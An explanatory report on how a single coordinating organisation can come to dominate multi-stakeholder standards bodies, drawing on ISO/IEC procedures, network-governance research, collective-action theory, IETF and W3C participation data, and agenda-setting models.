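# Dominance of one coordinating organisation in multi-stakeholder standards-setting

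## Standards bodies and the organisations that run them

A standard is a published document that records how several parties have agreed to make, test, measure or manage something, such as the thread on a bolt or the radio signal of a home wireless network. In multi-stakeholder standards-setting, different kinds of affected parties write the document together: the companies that sell a product, the companies and governments that buy it, researchers, and groups that speak for the public. They meet in a standards body, which may be a large international organisation or a new committee set up by a few firms. One coordinating organisation often does much of the work of calling meetings, keeping drafts in order, processing comments and finding money. This creates a risk of dominance, in which the coordinator, or whoever backs it, gains enough influence to keep other parties' views from getting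 a fair hearing.

### Why voluntary standards bind

Most standards are formally voluntary. The simplest way to make one binding is through a contract. A buyer cites the standard in a purchase order, and a seller who departs from it is in breach. Large buyers can shift a whole market this way. *Standards Stakeholders* (Updegrove, 2006), by a lawyer who helps set up standards consortia, gives the example of Wal-Mart, which told its top 100 suppliers to put standardised radio tags on their goods. Vendors' interest in the tags rose at once. Governments buy on a similar scale. In the United States, a 1995 act directs federal agencies to use suitable market standards instead of their own specifications. Massachusetts decided that its executive agencies would buy only office software that met a strict test of openness. Microsoft Office failed, and Microsoft set out to have its own file format adopted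 as an international standard.

Standards also gain force from law. Regulators refer to them in their rules, and national bodies may republish an international standard as their own. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the joint rulebook of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), notes at the start that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. To count as international, a standard should come from a process that meets six principles, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. How a committee works can therefore affect the legal weight of the standards it publishes.

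Updegrove ranks the groups involved in standards-setting, roughly from most to least influential, as vendors, commercial buyers, governments, individual practitioners, universities and consumers. Vendors have the most to gain or lose from a standard, so they invest the most, sometimes to block one. The ranking is a practitioner's judgement, but it is consistent with a count that Kai Jakobs and two co-authors published in 2001, in which 60% of participants in the working groups of three international bodies came from product vendors or service providers.

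### The life of a standard

Procedures vary between standards bodies. The ISO and IEC rules are a useful example because they are recent and define each party's role. The 2026 edition took effect on 5 October and replaced several overlapping rulebooks with one, as ISO (2026) announced to its committees in May. ISO and IEC members are national bodies. Those that join a committee as participating members must vote and contribute, while observers may comment and attend.

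The work starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, certain outside organisations in liaison with the committee, or the committee's secretariat (the staff who run it). The proposer does most of the work at this stage, arguing the case, writing the scope (the statement of what the document will cover), supplying a first draft or outline, and nominating a project leader. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five members, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. Expanding the scope later takes another two-thirds vote, which helps the proposer's original wording last.

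If no committee covers the subject, national bodies first vote on whether to create one. A management board then gives the secretariat to one national body, which must show that it can provide the necessary staff, travel money, translation and access to technical experts. The central offices in Geneva will not do the work for it. In return, the national body nominates the chair, sets the agenda, prepares the committee drafts, handles the comments, writes the minutes and advises on procedure. ISO/IEC require both the secretariat and the chair to act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote.

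A working group of experts drafts the standard. National bodies nominate most of these experts, who then act in a personal capacity. The project leader manages and edits the text, unless the committee appoints a separate editor. A committee draft then goes out for comment for eight weeks by default and 16 at most. Within four weeks of the deadline, the secretariat compiles the replies and proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revision, or moving on towards the ballot. If the secretariat proposes to skip the meeting, any two participating members can force one by objecting.

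Next the chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus, which under these rules means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no important interest still opposed on a matter of substance. The committee's leadership has a good deal of discretion because it also decides, case by case, which interests count as "concerned" and whether an objector represents an important part of them. Objections that do not prevent consensus are recorded, and the work continues.

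All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote formally on the enquiry draft and, if it needs technical changes, usually another six weeks to vote on a final draft. To pass, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. For example, if 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour and ten other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour, the draft has 70% of the participating members' votes but fails because 11 of the 40 total votes (27.5%) are negative.

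A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. The appeal can go from the parent committee to the management board and then to the governing council, whose decision is final. Appeals about a draft must raise a question of principle or a danger to the organisation's reputation, and work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. Companies and charities cannot appeal directly and have to persuade a national body to do so.

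Publication is mostly clerical. The central office corrects errors, issues the text within six weeks and holds the copyright. Questions about what a clause means then follow, typically from testing laboratories and certifiers. The chair and the committee's secretary decide with the central office whether a question calls for a clarification or a change to the standard. The group that maintains the text answers requests for clarification, but its answers must not change any requirement.

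On 1 May 2027, ISO will introduce new rules for revising standards. Each standard will have a "stability date", at most five years away for a first edition, before which the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A subgroup or the secretariat normally prepares the recommendation. The central office also cancels new projects that do not reach the final-approval stage within 36 months, although this limit can be extended once by up to a year. Such deadlines make a competent secretariat more valuable to everyone on the committee.

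Members hold the votes throughout, but the secretariat, or the chair it nominated, prepares most of the questions they vote on. ISO and IEC divide the work between a national secretariat, a working group and a central office. Other bodies give more of it to one organisation. EIMA is an American trade association for makers of insulated wall cladding, and under its *Standards Development Procedures* (2026), its staff and consultants run the process and take on further duties assigned by its board. The coordinator can also be a public body. Under its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), NIST, a US government laboratory, gathers evidence of consensus by canvass, which means polling interested parties on a draft.

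### Three ways to govern a network

A standards committee is a group of independent organisations with a common task and no boss. Public administration research calls such groups networks. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal alongside their own, and distinguishes three ways of governing one. All members may govern together, with no separate administration. One member may act as lead organisation, coordinating the major decisions while still taking part as a member; it may pay the running costs itself or control access to outside funding. Finally, the members or a government may set up a separate administrative organisation whose only job is to run the network. This organisation can be a single facilitator or a full office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members.

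No form is best everywhere. Provan and Kenis expect each to work under different conditions and to lean a different way on three tensions.

| | All members together | Lead organisation | Separate administrative organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Widely shared | Narrow, centred on the leader | Moderately to widely shared |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
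| Need for coordinating skill | Low | Moderate | High |
| Efficiency or inclusion | Inclusion | Efficiency | Closer to balance, favouring efficiency |
| Internal or external legitimacy | Internal | External | Both, one after the other |
| Flexibility or stability | Flexibility | Stability | Stability |

Coordination gets harder as a network grows, because six organisations make 15 pairs that may need to talk to each other and twenty make 190. Provan and Kenis put the comfortable limit for shared governance at fewer than six to eight members. In larger networks, people either neglect common business or are overwhelmed by it. Under a lead organisation, members need to trust the leader but can be wary of each other, whereas a separate administrator depends on members who trust each other enough to supervise it together. A lead organisation can also keep a network working towards a goal that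 its members only partly agree on, although Provan and Kenis doubt that this lasts. It may lack the coordinating skills the network needs, such as raising money, monitoring quality and settling disputes, and be reluctant to pay for them.

Each choice about how to govern a network involves a trade-off. Wide involvement builds commitment but takes time. Internal legitimacy, the members' own belief that working together is worthwhile, can suffer when one organisation represents the network publicly and deals with funders on everyone's behalf. A stable structure is reliable for members and outsiders but adapts slowly. Provan and Kenis also expect shared governance to centralise gradually, as members tire and a few end up doing most of the work. Once a leader or a separate administrator is in place, they think a return to shared governance is unlikely.

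Fifteen years later, van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed 1,357 articles that cite the original and kept 184 empirical studies of whole networks (*Modes of network governance revisited*, 2023). They found all three forms in practice. Among studies of a single form, 12 described shared governance, 35 a lead organisation and 50 a separate administrative organisation, though these counts show what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what is common. Support for the four conditions was weaker. Only six studies examined all four, and the reviewers call the evidence "small and primarily anecdotal". A few cases supported the predictions for separate administrative organisations, while one study of lead organisations partly contradicted the predictions on trust and on agreement about goals.

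The cases give mixed evidence on how networks drift between forms. The European network of national human rights institutions moved from informal shared governance to a lead organisation and then to a separate administrator, as predicted. Another network moved from a lead organisation part of the way back to shared governance while its members were repairing trust. Van den Oord and colleagues, who include Kenis, an author of the original paper, conclude that all eight of the original propositions have yet to be verified. Most of the 184 studies were case studies, and 68 came from health and social work, fields somewhat removed from standards committees. The three forms are therefore safe to use as descriptions, but the predictions are better treated as informed guesses.

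The scheme describes ISO and IEC quite well. A national body that holds a committee's secretariat is a lead organisation, since it must also intend to take an active part in the committee's work. The Geneva offices are separate administrators. Under the duty to act in "a purely international capacity", a lead organisation must behave as if it were a separate administrator. However, van den Oord and colleagues found that even neutral administrators can hold control, authority and influence over members.

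### Busy coordinators, dominant coordinators and the parties behind them

This report follows the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) in defining dominance as leadership or influence that comes from greater strength, leverage or representation and keeps other views from fair consideration. ANSI applies the definition to individuals and organisations as well as to whole interest categories. A coordinating organisation gains leverage by doing most of the work, but it dominates only if opposing views do not get fair consideration as a result.

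A coordinating organisation can dominate while doing fairly little, provided that it controls the few steps at which objections are accepted or rejected. For example, two secretariats might each write nine-tenths of a standard. One circulates every comment, gives a reasoned reply to each and redrafts when the committee votes against it. The committee may depend on it heavily, but other views are considered. The other decides on its own which objections are substantial and sends out its revised text too late for anyone to study it. Only the second is dominant, and it would be just as dominant if someone else had written most of the standard.

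A coordinating organisation may itself be directed by its founders or funders. In many consortia, a member's say in strategy depends on how much it pays. In 2006 Updegrove put top-level dues at typically $10,000 to $50,000 a year, and as much as $1 million in the most ambitious efforts. Those dues bought a board seat, or a place in the small pool of members who shared out most of the seats. The board decided which standards the consortium would start. The staff can therefore run every committee impeccably while a few founders or funders decide what the committees may work on. In principle, a secretariat with no dominant funder can also favour its own drafts, methods or survival.

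The two situations look alike from the outside because in both the same organisation's name is on the agenda and the drafts, but they need different remedies. Replacing the secretariat would change little in a consortium that sells board seats. Where the problem is a secretariat that filters objections, reforming the board would not stop the filtering.

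## How the work comes to rest on one organisation

A company that adopts a published standard gets the same text whether or not it helped to write it. Most of the organisations that stand to benefit therefore have little incentive to help with the drafting, which helps explain why one of them, or a coordinator they pay, so often ends up doing the work.

### Why one party drafts and the rest wait

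The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of the problem in 1965. *collective action* (Olson 2008), his later summary for a dictionary of economics, uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on a crop. Farmers get the same higher price whether or not they pay dues to the lobby, and a single farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, and the lobby may never form even though every farmer would like it to succeed. Economists call a benefit like the higher price a public or collective good, meaning that nobody can exclude other members of the group from it.

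The incentive to contribute shrinks as the group grows. If one of ten identical firms makes a joint effort alone, it bears the whole cost and receives a tenth of the benefit. With a million beneficiaries, it would receive a millionth. But real groups are rarely so uniform, and Olson argues that in unequal ones the party that wants the good most may find it worth providing some of it alone. Everyone else then receives that amount without paying and has no reason to add to it. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". In standards-setting, the exploited party gets something back, because whoever writes the text has the first say in what it requires.

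In an invented example, drafting a standard costs 100. One large organisation values the finished standard at 150, and nine smaller ones value it at 20 each. No small organisation will spend 100 to gain 20. The large one drafts the standard alone because it still gains 50 after paying the full cost, and the other nine receive benefits worth 180 without paying anything. If the large organisation valued the standard at only 90, it would lose 10 by drafting alone, so nobody would draft it, even though the standard would be worth 270 to the ten combined and cost 100.

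In general, a party acts alone only if its share of the total benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit. If the large organisation values the standard at 150, its share is 45% (150 of 330), which is above the threshold of 30% (a cost of 100 divided by 330). If it values the standard at 90, its share is 33% and the threshold is 37%, so it does not act alone. Having 99 small beneficiaries instead of nine would raise the total benefit to 2,070, but there would still be no draft because no party's own benefit would exceed the cost.

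The example assumes that the ten act independently. If they bargained, a small organisation could offer the large one 11 towards the cost, and both would be better off than with no standard. Olson expects such deals in groups small enough for each member to notice what the others do, but not in very large ones. Someone also has to propose the deal, collect the money and check that the work gets done, which is already a coordinator's job. Bargaining is less useful to an organisation that values the standard at 150. It could threaten to stop unless the others contribute, but it would lose 50 by stopping and each of the others would lose only 20, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

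The same logic limits how much work gets done. Suppose a set of worked examples for small firms would cost another 30, and would be worth 25 to the large organisation and 10 to each of the other nine. The examples would add 115 in total benefit, but the large organisation would lose 5 by writing them, so it leaves them out.

Taking part can also bring private rewards, which Olson calls selective incentives. Professional associations, for example, offer their members certification and referrals. In standards work, Updegrove lists royalties from patents that every user of the standard must license, a head start in the market, and a chance to steer the market towards a company's existing product plans. These rewards go mainly to large vendors. Olson likewise argues that, in collective action generally, established, well-placed groups have better access to selective incentives than newcomers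 or people on low incomes, so organised action tends to favour those who are already well off.

Some evidence from standards-setting fits the idea that those with the most at stake do the most work. Alshadafan (2023), in *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, used two decades of data on the IEC and found that a country's participation depends on the strength of its electrotechnical industry as well as its general economic power. China now participates as much as the most active members.

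Olson's claim about group size is contested. Some economists argue that a larger group can produce more of a good that is not used up when members use it, such as a published standard. His argument also applies less well to an independent secretariat funded by dues or grants than to a company that will use the standard. Such a secretariat exists because someone has already found a way to pay for the work.

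### What deepens the dependence

As a standard spreads, more parties usually acquire a stake in it and could in principle share the work, but several things hinder this.

One reason the work comes to rest on one organisation is that every participant has to read the drafts and follow the discussion, whether it wants to change one clause or fifty. *Who influences standardisation processes?* (Ingvarson, 2025) gives an idea of the burden. Ingvarson joined the committees as a working member and recorded 38 meetings of an ISO task group that was considering whether to revise a well-known standard on risk management. The meetings lasted about an hour and a half each and were spread over almost three years. They were all online, so nobody had to pay for travel, but 17 people who had signed up never came, and another eight came only once or twice.

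Taking part in standards-setting has become a longer commitment in some organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core technical standards and publishes them as documents called RFCs. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found that the average time from first draft to publication grew from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, so a company that wants to see a document through has to commit staff for more than three years. The IETF has no membership fee and anyone can join in, but Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysing Internet Standards Data*, a working draft on how to study standards bodies, that effective participation can still depend on time, funding, travel and an employer's support.

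Doing the work also builds skills and contacts. In the international, European and Swedish groups that Ingvarson joined, many members did not know the voting practices or who made which decisions, and experienced participants had a strong advantage. Some of them closed down discussions by saying that another standards body had already covered the topic, even when this was not entirely true, and newcomers could not easily check. Jargon and weak English put people at a further disadvantage.

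Khare, Karan and colleagues, in *The Web We Weave*, found a similar pattern in IETF records from 2000 to 2019. People who reached the most influential tenth of participants stayed there for at least six or seven years on average, and newcomers took longer and longer to get there. Influence was also linked to holding office. In the year before they first chaired a working group, 87.5% of chairs were already among the top fifth of participants on the mailing lists. In the year after, their influence on the lists and as authors grew further. Activity may lead to a post and the post to more activity, but the records cannot separate the advantage of holding a post from the ability that earned it.

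The coordinator usually keeps the documents and runs the tools. Over time it accumulates draft files, comment histories, contact lists and a memory of why the committee settled each point as it did. A successor would have to obtain or reconstruct all this. How much that matters depends on how much is public. The IETF publishes its drafts, minutes and email archives, so an outsider can at least read the history. Perkins and colleagues point out that other bodies vary widely in what they release, and that keeping good public records costs money.

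A standards body can also come to depend on whoever supplies its tools. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), a set of slides from a research project on internet standards, reports that the code-hosting site GitHub has almost entirely replaced mailing lists at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web. Microsoft owns GitHub and is also one of the largest participants in the W3C. The W3C would now find it awkward to work without a service that one of its members runs, although this does not give Microsoft control over the standards.

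Funders may add to the concentration. Each grant takes work to assess, negotiate and monitor, so a foundation or ministry can save effort by giving one grant of 500,000 instead of five of 100,000. The organisation that already keeps the records and knows the members is the natural choice, and completing one grant makes it a safer choice for the next. This is an inference from how grants work, and it is harder to document than the cost of meetings or the value of experience.

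Finally, members may stop sending people because someone else is already doing the work. This is sensible for each member, as it was for the nine small organisations in the example. The work then falls on fewer people, who become more expert and harder to replace. Updegrove warns that without steady recruitment, long-lived committees can turn into clubs of familiar faces. Several of Ingvarson's groups were short of members. One went on hold for lack of participants, and two others could not replace chairs or convenors who had resigned. Jobs often went to whoever volunteered, whether or not they were suited.

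A similar pattern can form around an individual in open-source software. *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor* (2013) traces who assigned and passed on bug reports among the volunteers behind Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system. In an early period, the number of people assigning reports grew to about 170, and communication became less centralised. Later, while one central contributor was active, centralisation rose steadily. This is a single case, and the timing alone does not prove a cause, but it shows that a project with many capable volunteers can still come to rely on one of them.

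### How to measure concentration

A committee that wants to know how far it depends on one organisation first has to choose what to count. Drafts and edits show who produces the text, chairs and other posts show who runs the discussion, and the budget shows who pays. These can be different organisations. For example, a secretariat might do 70% of the drafting while one company supplies 80% of the secretariat's income. Reporting the two figures separately is better than averaging them, because an average would hide the difference between dominance by a coordinator and dominance by its funders.

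Several measures summarise how the work is shared. The simplest is the largest single share. Another is the smallest number of organisations that together do half the work. The concentration index uses all the shares and is the sum of the squared percentages. It runs from close to zero, when very many organisations each do a little, to 10,000, when one does everything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal contributors that would produce the same index.

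The table shows an invented committee of seven organisations before and after its leader leaves. The right-hand columns give each remaining organisation's share of the work that still gets done.

| Organisation | Share of work (%) | Share squared | Share after A leaves (%) | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 3,600 | – | – |
| B | 10 | 100 | 25 | 625 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 25 | 625 |
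| D, E, F and G (each) | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 156.25 |
| Total | 100 | 3,900 | 100 | 1,875 |

At the start, A does 60% of the work and the index is 3,900, equal to about 2.6 equal contributors. After A leaves, no one is doing that 60%, and the other six organisations would have to do two and a half times as much as before to keep up. Yet the index drops to 1,875, or about 5.3 equal contributors, which makes the committee look far more balanced.

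Very different committees can also have almost the same index. If two organisations each do 44% of the work and twelve others do 1% each, the index is 3,884. But if one of the two leaves, the other remains and may be able to take over. It therefore makes sense to give the largest share alongside the index, and to ask whether anyone else has done the same job.

Researchers often instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all participants contribute equally and approaches 1 when one of many does all the work. It measures inequality among participants but does not reflect how few there are. Two organisations that split the work evenly have a Gini coefficient of 0 but a concentration index of 5,000.

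These figures measure dependence rather than dominance, so a high index is only a reason to look more closely at how the committee treats dissent.

### What the counts show

The IETF is the easiest standards body to study because its records are public. In 2025 it had 8,590 participants, of whom 3,112 wrote drafts, and it published 208 RFCs. People take part as individuals, but technology companies employ some of them to work on standards full-time. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a comparison of internet governance with newer protocols for AI agents, notes that critics have called this corporate capture.

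Khare and colleagues made the most detailed measurement. They collected 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019 and linked two people whenever one replied to the other on a public list. They ranked everyone by how often they lay on the shortest chain of replies between two other people, a common measure of influence in a network. The top tenth sent 43.75% of the emails on average. Each year from 2010 to 2019, the same tenth wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts.

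Next they tested how much the community relied on these people by removing them from the network. Without the most influential 20% to 25%, the largest connected group of participants shrank by 90%. The IETF had nonetheless become more robust. Removing about 5% of participants cut the largest group by more than half in 2000–2004, but in 2015–2019 it took about 15%. The test is harsh because it assumes that nobody steps in when a central person leaves, but it is still useful for judging the trend.

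Khare and colleagues examined which organisations employed the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019. Ten organisations employed 342 of them (37%), and four equipment makers, Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper, employed about 253 (28%). These figures do not give every organisation's share, but the concentration index must be below 1,000, equivalent to more than ten equal contributors, however the 253 authors divide among the four companies. No single company is close to the position of organisation A in the invented committee. But large suppliers with similar interests have considerable weight as a group, which an index based on separate companies can understate.

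Influence also seems to help a draft succeed. Only about a fifth of IETF drafts are adopted by a working group, the step at which the IETF takes up an individual's proposal. Khare and colleagues tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts would succeed. A highly connected author raised a draft's chances, as did an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper. The predictions were better than guessing but far from accurate, so much depends on other things, presumably including the quality of the draft.

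The leading companies do change. McQuistin and colleagues found that Huawei and Google had gained influence at the IETF while Nokia and Microsoft had lost it. Experience and contacts therefore don't keep the same companies in the lead indefinitely, at least in a body with open records and no membership fee.

More recent data suggest that the work is no longer spreading to more organisations. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, traced 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The diversity of organisations grew at first, then levelled off, and may have declined on some measures, including authorship of RFCs. In their slides on the study, Zhang and colleagues report fewer people and less activity, with concentration roughly stable. Stable concentration can still be a concern if the number of people able to do the work is falling.

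*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) covers the IETF's working group chairs and the area directors above them, who each oversee many groups and make up less than 1% of active participants. People in higher posts send a disproportionate share of the messages, and their share has been growing. The growth is partly due to an increase in the number of chairs, perhaps because groups now want at least two as a sensible precaution against depending on one person, who may be ill or have a conflict of interest.

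Only paying members, staff and invited experts can join the W3C's chartered groups, which include the working groups that write standards. Anyone can join its open groups, where people often try out new ideas. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, counted the people from each organisation in both kinds of group in July 2024. Representation was more concentrated in the chartered groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68 compared with 0.44 in the open groups. In the chartered groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of the representatives. Google had the most representatives across all groups, with 693, followed by Microsoft. Excluding the invited experts, the four largest participants all make web browsers.

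Xavier and colleagues estimate that the difference between the two kinds of group had a 1.1% probability of arising by chance. They suggest that the membership fee favours larger organisations and those keener to influence standards. This is plausible and fits the argument about fixed costs, but large companies also have a stronger reason to send people to a group that can issue a standard. Each organisation has one vote at the W3C however many people it sends, so extra representatives mainly help it contribute to discussions and follow several groups at once.

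Ingvarson's count covers a much smaller body, the ISO task group on risk management. Its 49 active participants made 1,784 spoken or written contributions, excluding greetings. The five most active people made 46% of them, the top six at least half, and the top ten 72%. The concentration index for individuals is about 655, the same as if roughly 15 people had contributed equally. This distribution is uneven but not extreme for a group whose meetings drew about 22 people on average.

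These numbers are in different units (people at ISO, authors and their employers at the IETF, representatives at the W3C), so they can't be used to rank the three bodies. Still, going by these numbers, the work in established standards bodies usually seems to fall to a busy minority from a handful of large organisations. Heavy reliance on one participant, as in the invented committee, may be more common in small or new bodies that leave fewer public records.

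### What the counts miss

The choice of measure can change which organisation appears to lead. *The WebStand Project* (2010) covers 20,697 emails that about 3,000 people sent to W3C lists between 2002 and 2006. Microsoft's 20 participants posted nearly twice as many messages as IBM's 35, but IBM had twice as many authors and finished standards as Microsoft. According to Sodestream's slides, people who also take part in the IETF send around 20% of the W3C's messages but write only about 5% of its documents, so measuring influence by email alone would overstate theirs.

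Messy records tend to make concentration look lower than it is. The IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* list China Mobile and its units under several names, including the misspellings "China Moblie" and "China Mobile Research Istitute". If organisation A's 60% in the invented committee were split this way between two names with 30% each, the index would fall from 3,900 to 2,100 without any change in who did the work. Zhang and colleagues could find an employer or other affiliation for only 41% of the people they traced. Perkins and colleagues add that one company may be a subsidiary of another, and that consultants may be working for clients who do not appear in the records.

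Important work can also happen before a standards body is involved. *Collaboration in the IETF*, by Welzl, Oepen and colleagues, describes two major protocols, SPDY and QUIC, that Google put into use before bringing them to the IETF. SPDY became the basis of HTTP/2, a version of the main protocol for loading web pages. QUIC went through five years of work at the IETF before publication in 2021. A count of IETF drafts and emails would include those five years, when many others took part, but would miss the earlier period when Google chose the original design alone.

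Contributions also differ in influence. A chair who ends a discussion with one sentence may affect the outcome more than a member who speaks ten times. Ingvarson saw some chairs open a topic by stating their own position, which would count as one contribution in a tally. Perkins and colleagues warn that agenda-setting, informal coordination and negotiation are extremely hard to infer from archived messages. Interviews can help, but they take time and skill, and people may be reluctant to describe how they got their way.

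The coordinator's own work is probably the biggest omission. Ingvarson did not count the convenor or the secretary, and the W3C figures cover the people that outside organisations send. Much of the IETF research relies on emails and named authors. A secretary who sorts 200 comments, prepares the agenda and finds next year's funding may not appear as the author of anything. The existing data therefore show dominance by participating companies much better than dominance by a coordinator. To measure its dependence on a secretariat, a committee would also have to count staff hours, compare them with members' hours, and note which tasks only the secretariat has ever done.

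## How the coordinator influences what the standard says

A coordinator with no vote can still influence a standard by settling a question before the ballot, letting time run out before an objection is discussed, or explaining afterwards what an unclear clause means. Counting drafts or staff hours would capture little of this influence.

### From the scope to the meaning of a clause

The scope determines which questions a committee may discuss. If a standard for testing a product covers accuracy but not energy use, a member who cares about energy use has to get the scope widened before the committee need consider its arguments. The best time to object is therefore at the start. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies and a Chinese ministry asked the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to study a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. According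 to Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, European governments objected while the project was still only a proposal, saying that they saw no evidence that the existing arrangements had failed and that such work belonged in bodies like the IETF.

Whoever writes the invitations can exclude people through the criteria they set. For example, a call for experts with ten years' experience of building a product will attract producers and few users. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) point out in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that ISO guidance from 2019 makes the convenor of a working group responsible for its balance of interests, and requires a new call for experts if the balance is poor. This check depends on the convenor admitting that the balance is poor.

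The first draft sets the standard's structure and definitions, and its wording stands on any point that nobody thinks to question. Other members can propose changes, but writing a rival draft takes nearly as much work as writing the original.

Short review periods are hardest on members with few staff. A company with a standards department may be able to study a 200-page revision in a week, while a charity whose only expert is a volunteer probably can't. An editor working between meetings can also change a standard's substance while tidying its language. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so replacing "should" with "shall" turns advice into an obligation.

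The coordinator sorts the comments and usually proposes a reply to each. It can merge a strong objection with a weaker one, or label a disagreement about substance as a matter of wording. Members with little time tend to check only the replies to their own comments. The chair then judges whether the remaining objections are serious enough to prevent consensus. After the standard is published, an official interpretation of a clause can have the same effect as an amendment, without a vote.

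The table gives the remedies open to other participants at each step, and the records that would help to reveal abuse.

| Step | What others can do | Records to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the scope | Propose different wording or a separate project, and ask for a vote | Rejected proposals, with reasons |
| Choosing whom to invite | Nominate people; ask for a new call | Everyone who was invited, applied or was turned away, with employers |
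| Writing the first draft | Offer alternative clauses; ask for competing drafts | Dated early versions and their authors, including work from before the committee first met |
| Timing meetings | Ask for a postponement or written comments | When each document went out, when comments closed, and who asked for more time |
| Editing between meetings | Compare versions; insist that the committee approve changes of substance | Marked-up texts that link each change to a decision |
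| Answering comments | Reject a proposed reply and ask for a discussion | Each original comment next to its reply and the final decision |
| Judging consensus | Object in writing, ask for a vote, appeal | Unresolved objections and the chair's reasons for overriding them |
| Interpreting the text | Ask the full committee to review the answer | The question, who asked it, who wrote the answer, and their interests |

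A single irregularity, such as a late document, proves little because it may be an accident. Ten late documents on subjects where the coordinator expected to lose would need an explanation.

### How far a take-it-or-leave-it draft can move the result

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power comes from controlling the proposal alone. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a local budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed. In Oregon, for example, that level depended on what the school district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that he or she wants the largest budget voters will accept.

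The same reasoning applies to a draft standard. Suppose that strictness runs from 0, meaning no standard, to 100, which is what the drafter wants. The middle voter, with as many members wanting less as wanting more, would like 40. Each member prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own ideal. Having no standard is 40 points away from the middle voter's ideal, and so is a standard at 80. The middle voter will therefore accept anything up to 80, and the members who want a stricter standard will too, which makes a majority. In general, the strictest draft that can pass is twice the middle voter's ideal minus the fall-back, here 2 × 40 − 0 = 80. (At exactly 80 the middle voter is indifferent, so a careful drafter would propose slightly less.)

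If members can freely amend the draft, the result returns to 40. Someone proposes 70 instead of 80 and wins, because the middle voter and everyone who wants less prefer it. Someone else then proposes 60, and so on. This stops at 40, because no change in either direction can win a majority. Being able to prevent amendments therefore moves the result 40 points in the drafter's favour.

The outcome depends on the fall-back as well as the draft. If a standard already exists at 20, the drafter can get only 60. If the existing standard is at 60, the drafter can't make it stricter, but a drafter who alone can start a revision can keep it at 60 by doing nothing, even though most members would like it lower. Romer and Rosenthal found that, in general, the worse the fall-back is for voters, the more the agenda setter can get. A coordinator therefore gains by persuading members that a failed vote would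 be a disaster.

The voting rule also affects how much influence the drafter has. If nine members have ideals of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, a simple majority needs five votes, and a draft at 80 can pass. A two-thirds rule needs six, so the drafter must also win over the member at 30, who will accept nothing above 60. But a two-thirds rule can also protect the drafter. If amendments need six votes too, a draft that starts at 50 will stay there, because only five members want it lower.

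These results rest on strong assumptions: only one party can make a proposal, there is only one vote, everyone takes part, nobody trades favours, and the setter knows what each voter wants. The figure of 80 also assumes that members dislike a standard that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. Rosenthal, one of the model's two inventors, says in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

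Most committees depart from these assumptions in ways that weaken the drafter. Members can usually propose amendments, and they can reject a draft if they expect a better one. The drafter may not know how much members will accept. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) models this situation, with an agenda setter who can try again after each rejection and learns from the votes. Companies can also ignore a voluntary standard, so few may adopt a draft that passes at 80.

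Other departures help the drafter. Lupia (1992) considers referendum voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what its sponsor wants, but who may have credible endorsements to rely on. Members of a standards committee who haven't read a long draft are in a similar position, and may follow an organisation they trust.

Repeated votes can also strengthen a coordinator that sets the agenda, even when voters look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four possible policies, which could be four versions of a standard. The coordinator has no vote but makes all the proposals.

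| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | W | X | Y | Z |
| Member 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Member 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Member 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Z is the existing standard. The members vote three times, each time choosing between the current text and an alternative that the coordinator proposes. The coordinator first proposes Y. If the members accept Y, the next two votes will lead to X and then to W. If they refuse, the next two votes will lead to Y and then to X. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, and the result is W. All three members prefer Z to W, but they cannot keep Z because members 2 and 3 would replace it with Y if it survived to the last vote.

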